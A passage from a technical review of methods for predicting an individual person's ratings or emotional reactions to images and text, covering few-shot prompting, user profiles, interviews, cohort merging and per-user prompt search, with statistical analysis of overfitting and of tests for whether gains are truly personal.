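| 4 | 31.6% | 32.1% | 29.9% | 30.6% |
| 8 | 35.1% | 36.1% | 27.8% | 29.4% |
| 16 | 39.7% | 42.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 42.8% |

Four examples made the model less accurate in three of the four conditions. The exception was text without a persona, which had started with the lowest accuracy. With 32 examples, text with a persona reached 44.4% accuracy, the best result in the study. The persona's remaining advantage over text alone was 2.3 points, which could be chance with 579 test ratings, although the persona also helped in the image condition.

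The regression suggests why so few examples can hurt. Suppose each rater has a usual level of arousal. Let $b$ be the variance between people's levels and $w$ the variance of one person's ratings around their own level. A model that ignores the examples estimates a person's level with an average squared error of $b$, while one that uses the average of $n$ examples as its estimate has an error of $w/n$.

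As percentages of the total variance, $b$ is roughly 18.6 and $w$ is 68.3. With four examples, the error is 17.1, barely below $b$. If the model also fails to allow for differences between the posts, $w$ rises to 81.4 and the error to 20.4. The error then exceeds $b$, so the examples do more harm than good. With 32 examples, the error falls to 2.5 even without allowing for those differences.

Four examples would still help a model that weighted them correctly. Even with $w$ at 81.4, a prediction about halfway between the population's average and the user's would cut the error to 9.7. Hu and Collier similarly suspect that the model gives too much weight to a few noisy ratings.

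This cannot be the whole explanation for images, because accuracy without a persona fell further at eight examples, where the error from averaging is only about 10. The model was evidently worse at learning from a series of screenshots than from descriptions of them, even though a single screenshot gave it more information. At 32 examples, the image versions were exactly right slightly more often than with no examples, but with a persona their mean error was still slightly higher (0.858 against 0.841). For a model with this weakness, it may be better to describe the user's past pictures in words and show only the new one.

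### Newer models and models trained to use examples

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are long out of date. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on the iNews data in *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*. Of the general models they report, GPT-5.6-sol predicted arousal best, with a mean error of 0.893 when given the text of the post and the rater's profile. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a mean error of 0.914 with the same kind of input. The test ratings may differ, but these results give little sign that better models have solved the problem of predicting one person's arousal from a profile.

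Training made a larger difference. Shi and colleagues had a panel of language models judge which posts would produce a stronger response in the same person, and which people would respond more strongly to the same post. They turned these judgments into a ranking and trained a nine-billion-parameter model to reproduce it. With no past ratings in its prompt, that model had a mean error of 0.753 and was exactly right 42.3% of the time, close to what Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved with 32 examples and a persona.

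The researchers also tested few-shot examples on PluriHarms, a text-only dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI assistant were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean error was 0.196 for GPT-4.1, 0.195 for GPT-5, 0.176 for GPT-5.4 and 0.188 for GPT-5.6-sol. Kimi-K3, the best general model, had a mean error of 0.168. Newer models seem to make better use of a person's past ratings, but the improvement is modest and uneven. Shi and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, so it is unclear whether newer models still do worse with four examples than with none.

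Developers can also train a model to learn from examples in its prompt. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, did this for a competition on predicting how individual raters label text. Each training sequence contained one rater's answers, so the model was trained to predict each answer from that rater's earlier ones. For a new judgement, the prompt included as many of the rater's past answers as would fit in 3,000 tokens, or about 16 to 35. The system won the competition overall.

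In the irony task, which had 506 raters, the full system was wrong 28.9% of the time. Removing the raters' demographic details raised the error rate to 29.5%, and giving one example instead of many raised it to 30.5%. The examples helped only when the model had been trained to use them. With many examples but neither of the two training steps, the error rate was 33.6%, worse than always giving the most frequent label (31.6%).

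The sarcasm task gave a similar result. Cutting the examples to one increased the average error from 0.156 to 0.185, while removing demographics changed nothing. The demographics were far less detailed than the iNews questionnaire, which may be why removing them had no effect.

The choice of examples may matter as well as their number. *DeMeVa*, another entry in the competition, selected each rater's examples according to the labels the rater had given. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports tentative evidence that this helps a model match how a person uses a rating scale. If a user gives a 5 to one picture in fifty, a random handful of examples will probably not include a 5, and the model may then never predict a rating above 4 for that user.

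### Turning past answers into a profile

A written profile can preserve much of the information in a user's past answers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro summarized raters' past answers as descriptions of their values, and another model predicted new answers from those descriptions. On the four large datasets, the descriptions kept over 70% of the information in the past answers that helped the second model predict new ones. They were more informative than demographics in four of the five datasets that included demographics, and combining the two generally worked best.

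The details a profile leaves out can still make predictions less accurate. In Shi and colleagues' comparison on PluriHarms, GPT-4.1 had a mean error of 0.233 with a written value profile and 0.196 with the examples. A summary such as "prefers calm, bright scenes" might be true of the woman who feared the lake without mentioning deep water. A profile therefore makes the most sense when the examples are too long for the prompt or the user wants to check what the model has inferred.

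*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to images. Its model takes pictures that a user liked and disliked, writes a profile covering art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation, and uses it to predict which of two new pictures the user would prefer. The predictions were right for 92% to 97% of simulated users. But the researchers had defined each simulated user by preferences about the same five elements, so the profile format fit these users exactly.

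On PickaPic, which contains choices by real people, accuracy fell to 65.7%, the same as GPT-4o's. PickScore, which ignores the user, reached 67.9%, although its developers had trained it on that dataset. Xu and colleagues explain that the PickaPic labels mostly reflect general preferences, such as whether a picture matches its description. The method may therefore still work for real people's tastes, but results from simulated users cannot show that it does.

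A user who has rated nothing may still have posted a lot on social media. *SocialPersona* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could infer people's interests from up to two years of these posts. The benchmark covers 171 people, with an average of 177 posts and 130 images each, and human annotators checked the reference profiles. Given the whole timeline at once, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 for broad areas such as food or pets, but only 0.33 for specific interests within them. Splitting the timeline into chunks raised the score for specific interests to 0.41. No model scored above about 0.12 on recent interests.

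The models typically erred by replacing several specific interests with one or two broad ones. Knowing someone's interests also isn't enough to predict their judgements. Someone who posts about sailing every week probably likes the sea, but may be more aware than most people of how dangerous a storm is.

### An interview on top of 255 ratings

Interviewers can ask people directly about what their timelines leave out. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, interviewed 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, and had each rate the beauty of 300 photographs from PARA on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. The photographs showed portraits, animals, scenes, buildings and plants, and PARA's raters had scored equal numbers of them low, middling and high. The researchers used 255 of each person's ratings to build predictors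 and kept 45 for testing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 conducted the interviews by text chat, with 35 questions in all. It asked about subjects and stories the person liked in images, physical reactions such as goosebumps, and general likes and dislikes. A second copy of the model analysed each answer and suggested what to explore next.

The prediction system had three parts. A conventional image network, trained on PARA's average scores and then fine-tuned on the person's own ratings, produced an initial estimate. Claude then examined the interview, along with photographs that a simple trial model had badly over- or underrated, and proposed features that might explain the errors. For the storm, one such feature might be "a scene that suggests danger". Another language model scored every photograph on each feature, and a small statistical model combined those scores with the network's estimate.

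The combined system had a mean error of 0.549, compared with 0.561 for the fine-tuned network alone. This improvement of about 2% was statistically significant and appeared for 21 of the 30 people. The error fell most for the photographs that people loved, by an average of 21% on the 59 test ratings of 5.

Abe and colleagues compared these predictors with several others. Six language models each received, as few-shot examples, 12 of the person's ratings from the same category as the test photograph. Other participants made predictions after studying all 255 ratings and the interview summary. The 30 people also rated the test photographs again at least two weeks later.

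On average, the human predictors had the largest error and the combined system had the smallest. The average rating of the other 29 participants was a less accurate predictor than most of the AI predictors. Both the combined system and the fine-tuned network came closer to people's original ratings than people did when they gave their ratings a second time. This is possible because a prediction can average out the noise in a new rating.

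Five participants predicted each person's ratings, and the table shows how often each predictor beat the best of the five.

| Predictor | Information about the person | Wins out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 255 ratings and interview | 22 |
| Fine-tuned network | 255 ratings | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12 ratings | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 12 ratings | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 12 ratings | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 ratings | 14 |
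| The person's second ratings | – | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 ratings | 10 |
| Average of the other participants | none | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 ratings | 5 |

This is a hard standard to meet, because luck partly determines which of the five is best. The results still show that newer releases were no better than older ones at using 12 examples. But the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is unequal, because the fine-tuned network had about 20 times as many ratings. The results don't show how well a language model would do with all 255 ratings.

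The human predictors did badly even though they had more information than the language models. Their errors tended to lean towards their own ratings of the same photograph, so they seem to have given their own opinion instead of predicting someone else's.

The evidence that the interview itself helps is weak. The system's mean error was 0.549 with the interview and 0.552 without it, and without it the system's advantage over the fine-tuned network was no longer statistically significant. Abe and colleagues conclude that the interview plays a crucial role, but they did not test whether the tiny difference in error could be due to chance.

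They also built nine other versions of the system, which differed in their statistical method and in whether they used the network's estimate. Eight of these had a lower error without the interview, and the ninth had the same error either way. The interview may have led Claude to propose features that matched what people said about their taste better than they matched how people rated photographs.

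An interview should matter most for someone who has rated nothing, but this study did not test that case. The search for features also took more work than the result seems to justify. It took about six hours of computing and $8 in fees per person, while fine-tuning the network took ten minutes.

People enjoyed the interviews and said they understood their own taste better afterwards. When asked whether the AI had understood their preferences, they gave an average of 5.5 out of 7, before it had predicted any of their ratings. Feeling understood is therefore poor evidence that a profile is accurate.

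### Borrowing from people with similar taste

Few users will rate 255 photographs. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PRAC, that makes better use of 10 or 100 ratings by choosing informative photographs for the user to rate and drawing on other users who seem to share the user's taste.

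The researchers start with an open multimodal model and train it to predict how the public's ratings of a photograph are spread over five levels, from poor to excellent. They use the full proportions instead of the average, so the model learns which photographs divide people. This gives each photograph $x$ a richness score for user $u$:

$$R_u(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{x,u}\,\|\,p_x).$$

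Here $p_x$ is the predicted distribution of ratings, $p_{x,u}$ is the prediction when the prompt also describes the user, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The first term is the standard deviation of the ratings. It is 0 for a photograph that everyone would rate 3, and 2 for a photograph that half of people would rate 1 and the other half 5. We learn much more about a user's taste from their opinion of the second photograph than from their opinion of the first.

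The second term is large when the description of the user changes the prediction. It depends on the model's assumptions about people who fit that description, which may be stereotypes. Stereotypes do less harm here than in a persona prompt because the user then rates the photograph and can correct a wrong assumption.

Next, the researchers fine-tune a small set of added parameters, known as a LoRA module, on the user's ratings. They compare users by how their ratings affect these parameters, and pick six earlier users who resemble the new one without being near copies of each other. The new user's model is a weighted average of those six users' modules,

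$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\theta_i,$$

with more weight on the most similar. In this formula, the new user's own ratings serve to find and weight the others, much as a shop recommends what similar customers bought.

Yang, Gu and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the photographs matches the user's order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table shows the averages for 40 test users from PARA.

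| Version | 10 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on random photographs | 0.634 | 0.672 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen photographs | 0.640 | 0.701 |
| Chosen photographs and merging | 0.707 | 0.733 |

With 10 ratings, nearly all the improvement came from merging. Choosing better photographs added only 0.006, perhaps because ten ratings are too few to train on, however informative they are. With 100 ratings, the two steps contributed about equally. Ten ratings plus other people's modules (0.707) worked better than 100 random ratings without them (0.672). The full system also beat plain fine-tuning on three other datasets, including one where people rated photographs from their own albums.

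Much of the system's accuracy comes from training the model to predict public opinion before giving it personal information. When the researchers skipped that training and fine-tuned the original model directly on 10 ratings, the correlation was 0.497. Including the training raised it to 0.634, a gain nearly twice as large as the one from 0.634 to 0.707. The comparison also lacks a version with no personal ratings, so it doesn't show how much 10 random ratings improve on predicting the same order for everyone.

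With 10 ratings, PRAC has only a small lead over other personalized systems, since the best earlier method reached 0.702. Rank correlation also doesn't detect when a system misjudges how high or low a user's ratings are overall, which Abe and colleagues' measure would. Merging requires ratings that the developer is free to use from many earlier users, 398 in the case of PARA.

### Which method suits how many ratings

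None of these studies compares all the methods on the same people with the same number of ratings, so any thresholds are approximate. The thresholds also depend on how noisy the judgement is. In the calculation for iNews, the break-even point for taking examples at face value was about four ratings. It would be lower for a judgement on which people differ more from each other and are more consistent when asked again.

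If a user has no past ratings, a profile is the only option, and the easiest way to get one is a questionnaire about the kind of judgement in question. An interview might be better, but that is untested. The user's social media posts can suggest broad interests to ask about.

Adding a user's past ratings to the prompt is risky when there are fewer than about ten, particularly if they are included as images. Someone who can use only a closed model should compare results with and without the ratings, and may do better by describing the pictures in words. Merging is a better choice for a developer with an open model and a pool of other users, because it has the strongest evidence with this few ratings.

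Few-shot examples become worthwhile once a user has given about 15 to 35 ratings. The best results came from combining them with a profile of the user. Examples that cover the user's whole range of ratings should help the model learn how that person uses the scale. A model trained on many other people's examples will probably use a new user's examples better than one without that training.

With 100 or more ratings from a user, fine-tuning is the best-supported method for images, and choosing which photographs the user rates also helps. Long prompts may become a serious alternative, since current models can accept far more than 32 examples, but the tests of prompting with images described here used no more than 32.

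## Searching for the best prompt for each user

A user's past answers can help choose the wording of a prompt even if the prompt includes none of them. Discrete prompt tuning automatically searches over prompts in ordinary language and scores each one by the model's accuracy when using it. To personalize a model this way, a developer runs the search separately for each user and counts an answer as correct only if it matches that user's label.

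Takahashi and colleagues did this for evoked emotion, using GPT-4o to write the prompts and LLaVA-v1.6, an open multimodal model with seven billion parameters, to judge the images.

### The search, step by step

1. GPT-4o writes six prompts. Its instructions ask for variety, for a role that the judging model should play, and for a choice among the eight Mikels emotions.
2. LLaVA judges all of the user's search images with each prompt. A prompt's score is the share of images on which LLaVA's answer matches the user's label.
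3. GPT-4o receives the three best and three worst prompts with their scores, and writes five new ones that are meant to do better.
4. LLaVA scores the new prompts, which join the pool. Steps 3 and 4 happen 20 times.
5. The researchers run this loop twice from the same six prompts. They do the same with two more sets of six, which makes six runs.
6. To judge a new image, LLaVA answers once with each of the highest-scoring prompts from all the runs, and the most frequent answer wins. Takahashi and colleagues do not state how many prompts vote.

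Each set of six starting prompts leads to $2 \times 20 \times 5 = 200$ more, so the search tries $3 \times 206 = 618$ prompts per user.

The search needs only the judging model's answers to score a prompt, so it works without access to the model's parameters. Fine-tuning needs the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each parameter affects the error. Computing it requires working backwards through the model. Training soft prompts, which are strings of trainable numbers placed before the text, also requires a gradient. Discrete prompt tuning instead uses a language model to propose wording that might score better. LLaVA's parameters are public, but the search did not use them, so it could also run on a closed model.

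Takahashi and colleagues describe the scored lists as "implicit gradients" that point towards the user's best prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) gives a reason for doubt. On a text task, choosing the best of five rewrites at each step worked better than accepting whatever the writer proposed, but testing a single rewrite before accepting it gave no significant benefit. The advantage seemed to come mainly from having many chances to find a good prompt.

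Takahashi and colleagues reply to a similar worry by pointing out that accuracy on the search images rose from round to round. But the best score so far can only rise as a search continues, even if the new prompts are random. A better control would be 618 prompts that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any scores.

Also, GPT-4o never saw the images, the user's labels or LLaVA's mistakes. All it learned about the user was how accurate a few prompts had been, so it could not have worked out, for example, that someone fears deep water.

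### What the experiment found

The 15 users came from the Affection dataset. Takahashi and colleagues chose people who had used each of the eight labels on several images, and left out those with very few or extremely many responses. Each user had labelled 864 images on average. The search used 30% of each user's images, or about 259 on average, and the other 70% formed the test set.

| Prompt | Test accuracy |
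|---|---|
| Prompt from an earlier study | 39.1% |
| First prompt, before tuning | 40.6% |
| Prompts tuned for another user | 40.4% |
| Prompt tuning limited to one run | 41.6% |
| One tuned prompt from all six runs | 43.1% |
| Tuned prompts from all six runs, with voting | 44.9% |

The test sets contain about 9,075 images in total, so the chance error in each accuracy is roughly half a percentage point. The full gain of 4.3 points is therefore too large to be luck in the choice of test images. It is less clear how far the gain extends to other people, because the researchers do not report how many of the 15 users gained.

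The most informative result is that another user's prompts scored 40.4%, no better than the first prompt. If tuning had only made the task clearer, they should have beaten it. The size of the personal gain is uncertain because the paper doesn't make clear whether the answers from the other user's prompts were also combined by vote. If they were, using the right person's prompts adds 4.5 points. If not, the fair comparison is with a single tuned prompt, and the gain is 2.7 points.

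Voting itself added 1.8 points. Different prompts make different mistakes, and voting cancels some of them. Voting across six untuned prompts might help just as much, but the researchers did not test that.

Starting again from new prompts seems to have helped more than refining old ones, since one run of 20 rounds gained only one point over the first prompt. This fits the view that a search succeeds by trying many different options.

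Even the best method was wrong more often than right. Two conventional image networks scored lower than LLaVA, at 36.7% and 30.7%. The paper leaves out some natural baselines, such as few-shot examples from the same user or a predictor that always names the user's most frequent emotion.

### What the search costs

Scoring 618 prompts on 259 images takes about 160,000 judgements per user, or 44 hours at one judgement a second. If a closed model charged a tenth of a cent per judgement, the search would cost $160 per user. Each later judgement would also take several calls instead of one because of the voting. Writing the prompts takes only 123 requests to GPT-4o.

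GEPA, a newer prompt optimizer, can avoid much of this testing by trying each proposed prompt on a small batch of examples first and fully testing only the promising ones.

The number of labels is harder to reduce. Takahashi and colleagues say they assume only "a few" labelled images, and they reject fine-tuning partly because it needs too many. But 259 labels is more than a few, and a user would spend 43 minutes providing them at ten seconds an image. Abe and colleagues fine-tuned an image network on 255 ratings per person in ten minutes, and Yang, Gu and colleagues got useful predictions from 10 ratings by borrowing from similar users. Those studies predicted ratings of beauty, so their accuracy is not comparable, but they make the case for searching over prompts weaker when the developer has an open model than when the model is closed.

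### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose each of the 618 prompts would be right 40.6% of the time in the long run. Their scores on 259 images would still differ by chance, and the search would pick the one that happened to score highest.

Some of the luck is common to all the prompts, because an easy set of images raises every score. Only the rest affects which prompt wins. If two prompts typically differ in whether they are right on a share $d$ of the images, the difference between their scores has a variance of $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. Each prompt contributes half of that, so its own luck has a standard deviation of

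$$e = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

With $d = 12\%$ and $n = 259$, this is 1.5 points. The largest of 618 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring prompt would therefore score about 4.7 points above the average prompt even if all the prompts were equally good. With 30 labelled images instead of 259, the gap would be nearly 14 points. Rewrites of the same prompt are not independent, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

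If the prompts really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true accuracies. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result from statistics to show that the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

If $s$ is also 1.5 points, the winning prompt will score about 6.6 points above the average prompt during the search, but only about 3.3 points above it on new images.

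The accuracies in the table above do not have this problem, because Takahashi and colleagues measured them on images that the search had not used. But overfitting does affect the search itself, which favors prompts that scored well by chance over better ones. This may also help explain why the researchers saw no noticeable improvement for anger, which they attribute to the small number of anger images. If 8 of a user's 259 images had that label, a prompt that got four of them right instead of two would raise the score by only 0.8 points. That is about half the size of $e$, so the improvement would have little effect on which prompt the search chose.

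Hu and Tang measured the exaggeration in Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for text tasks, such as sorting questions by type. With 16 examples for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on new ones. With 256 examples, almost exactly the number in the emotion experiment, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the instruction worse.

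They found the same problem in GEPA. When it started from an already good program and had 16 examples to select on, its reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found a milder version across 17 tuned prompts, which gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones.

Researchers can estimate how large a gain luck alone would produce. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) randomly resampled their test examples thousands of times and recalculated each prompt's gain each time. They then subtracted the gain that the prompt had actually shown, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain. In one test of detecting toxic comments, the best of 36 prompts improved accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 points,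 less than the 2.7 points that luck alone would have produced.

An individual user can guard against exaggerated gains by keeping some labels out of the search. Hu and Tang found that holding out 64 labelled examples removed the exaggeration on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. That error is larger than the whole gain in the emotion experiment, so someone with 100 labelled pictures could not tell whether such a search had helped.

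### The choreographer

Takahashi and colleagues publish a series of winning prompts. The first asks for the primary emotion that the image evokes and is 39.4% accurate. After ten rounds, the best prompt casts the model as a professional in emotion analysis (42.8%), and after twenty, as a professional in emotional interpretation (43.9%). The best prompt overall, at 45.4%, begins "As a choreographer expressing feelings through movement" and asks for the emotion most evident in the image.

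None of these prompts mentions the user. Only the first is about what the image evokes, and the next two are about what it "conveys" and "projects".

The researchers think the unusual role lets the model draw on emotional knowledge suited to this user. This is possible, since a choreographer might attend to posture and movement, and this user might react to the same things. But the new wording could also raise accuracy just by changing how often the model names each emotion.

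Suppose a user answers "contentment" for 60% of pictures and "awe" for 40%, and the model has no idea which pictures get which answer. If it says awe with probability $q$, it is right with probability

$$0.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.2q.$$

A prompt that reduced $q$ from 60% to 38.5% would raise accuracy by 4.3 points, which is the entire gain in the experiment. The same prompt would reduce accuracy for a user who answers "awe" more often than "contentment". The poor result with other users' prompts is therefore as consistent with this explanation as with the researchers' own.

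Takahashi and colleagues also report that accuracy rose for most of the emotions. This doesn't rule out a mere shift in how often the model gives each answer, because they pooled the 15 users for this analysis. For a single user, a model that answers "contentment" more often should do worse on awe, but when users are pooled, accuracy can rise for both. In a hypothetical example, two users label 100 pictures each. The first labels 80 of them "awe" and 20 "contentment", and the second does the reverse. A model that guesses between the two with equal probability gets 50% of the awe pictures and 50% of the contentment pictures right on average. If it instead guesses "awe" 80% of the time for the first user and 20% for the second, it gets an average of $80 \times 0.8 + 20 \times 0.2 = 68$ of the 100 awe pictures right, and 68 of the 100 contentment pictures, although it has no information about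 how either user sees any particular picture.

Marchenko and Somov found shifts of this kind. In their main test on toxic comments, 31 of the 36 prompts significantly changed the model's accuracy on whichever class it handled worse, toxic or harmless, but none significantly improved the average of the two accuracies. The prompts changed how readily the model labeled comments toxic, which raised its accuracy on one class and lowered it on the other.

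A user's habits in naming emotions are a real fact about that user, so a shift towards them is personalization of a limited kind. It just doesn't require a search. The developer could count the user's labels and correct the model's probabilities directly:

$$P_u(y \mid x) \propto P_\theta(y \mid x,p)\,\frac{\pi_u(y)}{\pi_m(y)},$$

where $\pi_u(y)$ is the share of the user's labels that are $y$ and $\pi_m(y)$ is the share of the model's answers that are $y$ on the same images. This takes 259 judgements instead of 160,000. With a closed model that hides its probabilities, the developer could state the user's proportions in the prompt, although models often fail to follow proportions they are given. If the correction worked as well as the winning prompts, the choreographer would have contributed nothing else.

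The experiment doesn't establish which of the two readings is correct, but the shift seems more likely to account for most of the gain. GPT-4o had no information about a user's taste to put in a prompt, but a single accuracy score is enough to identify a prompt that happens to favour the user's usual answers.

### Letting the prompt writer see the mistakes

Later work on text suggests that a search can capture more about a person if the prompt writer is shown the model's mistakes. *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts separately for two trained coders who had labelled people's messages to AI companions. The coders often disagreed. They gave the same label for how intimate a message was only 34.8% of the time.

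The researchers' own method uses a language model to read the errors on one coder's examples and turn them into general rules, such as how that coder distinguishes between two labels. With gpt-5.4-mini as the judge, average accuracy across four questions rose from 58.5% to 71.5% for the first coder and from 56.1% to 63.5% for the second.

Yuan and colleagues then swapped the two coders' prompts for the intimacy question. The first coder's labels were matched 75.2% of the time by that coder's own prompt and 51.4% of the time by the second coder's. The second coder's labels were matched 71.4% of the time by that coder's own prompt and 41.0% of the time by the first coder's. These gaps are much larger than the one in the emotion experiment, but they come from only 35 messages. Differences in how often each coder uses each label could again explain part of them.

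The researchers also compared search methods on the first coder's labels.

| Method | What guides the new prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 58.5% |
| OPRO | Earlier prompts and their results | 61.5% |
| CALICO's own method | Rules drawn from the errors | 71.5% |
| GEPA | Reflection on the errors | 73.8% |
| MIPROv2 | Search over instructions and few-shot examples | 73.9% |

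OPRO is closest to Takahashi and colleagues' method, and its gain of 3 points is close to the 2.5 points that a single tuned prompt gained for emotions. The methods that use the labelled examples themselves gained at least 13 points. But the coders were applying a written codebook, so many of their disagreements were probably about rules that someone can put into words, while a person's reasons for finding a storm frightening may be harder to state.

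Per-user search has worked less well where the user's record is messier. *HyperHarness* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran GEPA separately for each user on tasks such as recommending products and predicting ratings from past behaviour, and compared it with putting the user's recent history into the prompt. GEPA scored only 0.5 to 1.1 points higher on the three benchmarks with GPT-5.6-Luna, and it scored lower on all three with the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

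Tan and colleagues' own system searches in advance, on other users. It learns to write a small program that selects and explains the relevant parts of a person's history, then writes one for each new user without further search. It scored best in seven of nine comparisons, and its total cost fell below that of per-user search after roughly 9 to 35 users.

### Images and newer models

For images, researchers have mostly looked for one prompt that suits everybody. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for rating AI-generated pictures. They wanted the model writing the prompts to see the misjudged images, but its prompts got worse when it saw more images at once. So they had a model describe each picture in words, and tuned the instructions for the descriptions along with the judging prompt.

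On a set of human preference scores, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 25% to 34%, while OPRO reached 27%. With a Llama 4 model the advantage was smaller, at 36% against 34%. The method doesn't require labels from a crowd, so a developer could run it on one person's labels, though nobody seems to have tried this. The writer might then detect that the misjudged pictures all show deep water.

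Work that does personalize image judgements has moved towards other methods. *Undertone* (2026) keeps several multimodal models fixed and learns from many other raters how people's tastes tend to depart from the average. It then uses a new user's few ratings to select among these departures in a single calculation. This requires no search, but it needs the models' internal states, which are not available for closed models. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* searches over prompts for each user, but the prompts are for generating images. A trained predictor of the user's taste scores the images, so the user does not have to rate every attempt.

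Apparently nobody has repeated the emotion experiment with a current multimodal model, and the prompts it found may not carry over to one. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes optimized prompts as often transferable between models. But Marchenko and Somov tested four prompts that had clearly helped the group a model served worst, and none of the gains held on either of two other models. All four made GPT-4o-mini less accurate for that group. A developer who replaces the judging model should therefore expect to repeat the search for every user.

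## How to test whether a gain is personal

Suppose a developer tunes a prompt for Emi, the viewer from the earlier example who often disagrees with others, and accuracy on her labels rises from 40% to 46%. The new prompt may reflect her taste, but the gain could also come from a clearer statement of the task, a bias towards the emotions she names most often, or luck. Controls can rule out these last three explanations.

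### New pictures and a prompt for everyone

The developer should measure the gain on held-out pictures, because luck inflates the winning prompt's score on the pictures used in the search. Near-duplicates should stay on the same side of the split, because a correct answer about a second shot of the same storm is weak evidence that the prompt captures Emi's taste.

Next, the developer runs the same search once with all users' labels mixed together. If the resulting prompt also scores 46% on Emi's held-out pictures, the gain came from a better prompt for everyone. Takahashi and colleagues did not run this control.

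The personal and shared searches should try the same number of prompts. Fifteen users with 259 labels each provide nearly 3,900 labels, and a shared search that uses them all depends less on luck than one that uses 259. The developer should still limit the shared search to 259 labels when isolating the effect of using Emi's own labels. When deciding which prompt to give her, the developer should use all the labels, since a shared prompt would be chosen that way in practice.

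Deleting the personal information from a personalized system is not an adequate substitute for this control. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained added modules to give a fixed small language model a compressed version of six news articles from a user's history. The model then chose one of 15 categories for a new article. Hiding the history at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a system trained without histories was only 2.3 points less accurate than the personalized one. The 4.8-point drop includes the harm from removing an input that the system had learned to rely on.

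### A fair swap test

A swap test replaces Emi's prompt with another person's, produced by the same procedure. If the other person's prompt scores as well on Emi's pictures as her own does, the gain did not depend on the prompt being hers.

Both sides of the comparison need the same number of prompts and the same voting procedure. Otherwise a gain from voting will look like a gain from personalization, which remains a problem with the swap test in the emotion experiment.

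One other person's prompt might happen to be poor, so it is best to try everybody's. Let $A_{uv}$ be the accuracy on user $u$'s held-out pictures with the prompts tuned for user $v$. With $U$ users, the average personal gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u\left(A_{uu}-\frac{1}{U-1}\sum_{v\neq u}A_{uv}\right).$$

Every user's prompts count equally on both sides of the subtraction, so a prompt that works equally well for everyone cannot create a gain.

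The formula also compares each user with themselves, which matters because some people are much easier to predict than others. In the emotion experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 to 10 points between users. If we treated the results with own and swapped prompts as coming from two separate groups of 15 people, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{9.6^2+8.6^2}{15}} \approx 3.3 \text{ points},$$

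so even a gain of 4.5 points could be chance. If the gain varied between users by only 3 points, the paired standard error would be $3/\sqrt{15}$, or about 0.8 points. Takahashi and colleagues do not publish the differences for individual users, so the actual paired error is unknown.

*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) recommends a permutation test on users' individual gains. One version flips the sign of each gain at random, thousands of times, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. A simpler check is to count the users who gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, 12 or more of 15 users would gain only 1.8% of the time.

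Claims about which users benefit need many test items per person. Romanova and colleagues had about five items per person. A tenth of the users seemed to account for half of the effect, but the effect was about as concentrated in simulated data where everyone benefited equally.

### What else changes in a swap

Another person's history usually differs in topic as well as taste, so Romanova and colleagues tried several replacements, including artificial histories assembled from many other users' articles.

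| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on text and category | 78.4% |
| None (separately trained system) | 77.1% |
| Only the categories of the user's own articles | 76.7% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| Only the categories of a random user's articles | 68.0% |

Replacing the user's history with a random user's lowered performance by 10.1 points, although the user's own history had added only 2.3. Most of the drop therefore came from the misleading history. The categories alone reproduced 86% of the gap between the two histories, and using a closely matched history instead of a random one reduced the gap to 0.9 points.

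The researchers also tested users who were not in the training data. For these users, replacing their history with a random user's still lowered the score by 7.9 points, but their own history scored only 0.65 points higher than a similar user's, a difference that could easily be chance. A trained system may use a familiar history to identify a user and apply what it learned about them in training, so developers should test such systems on new users.

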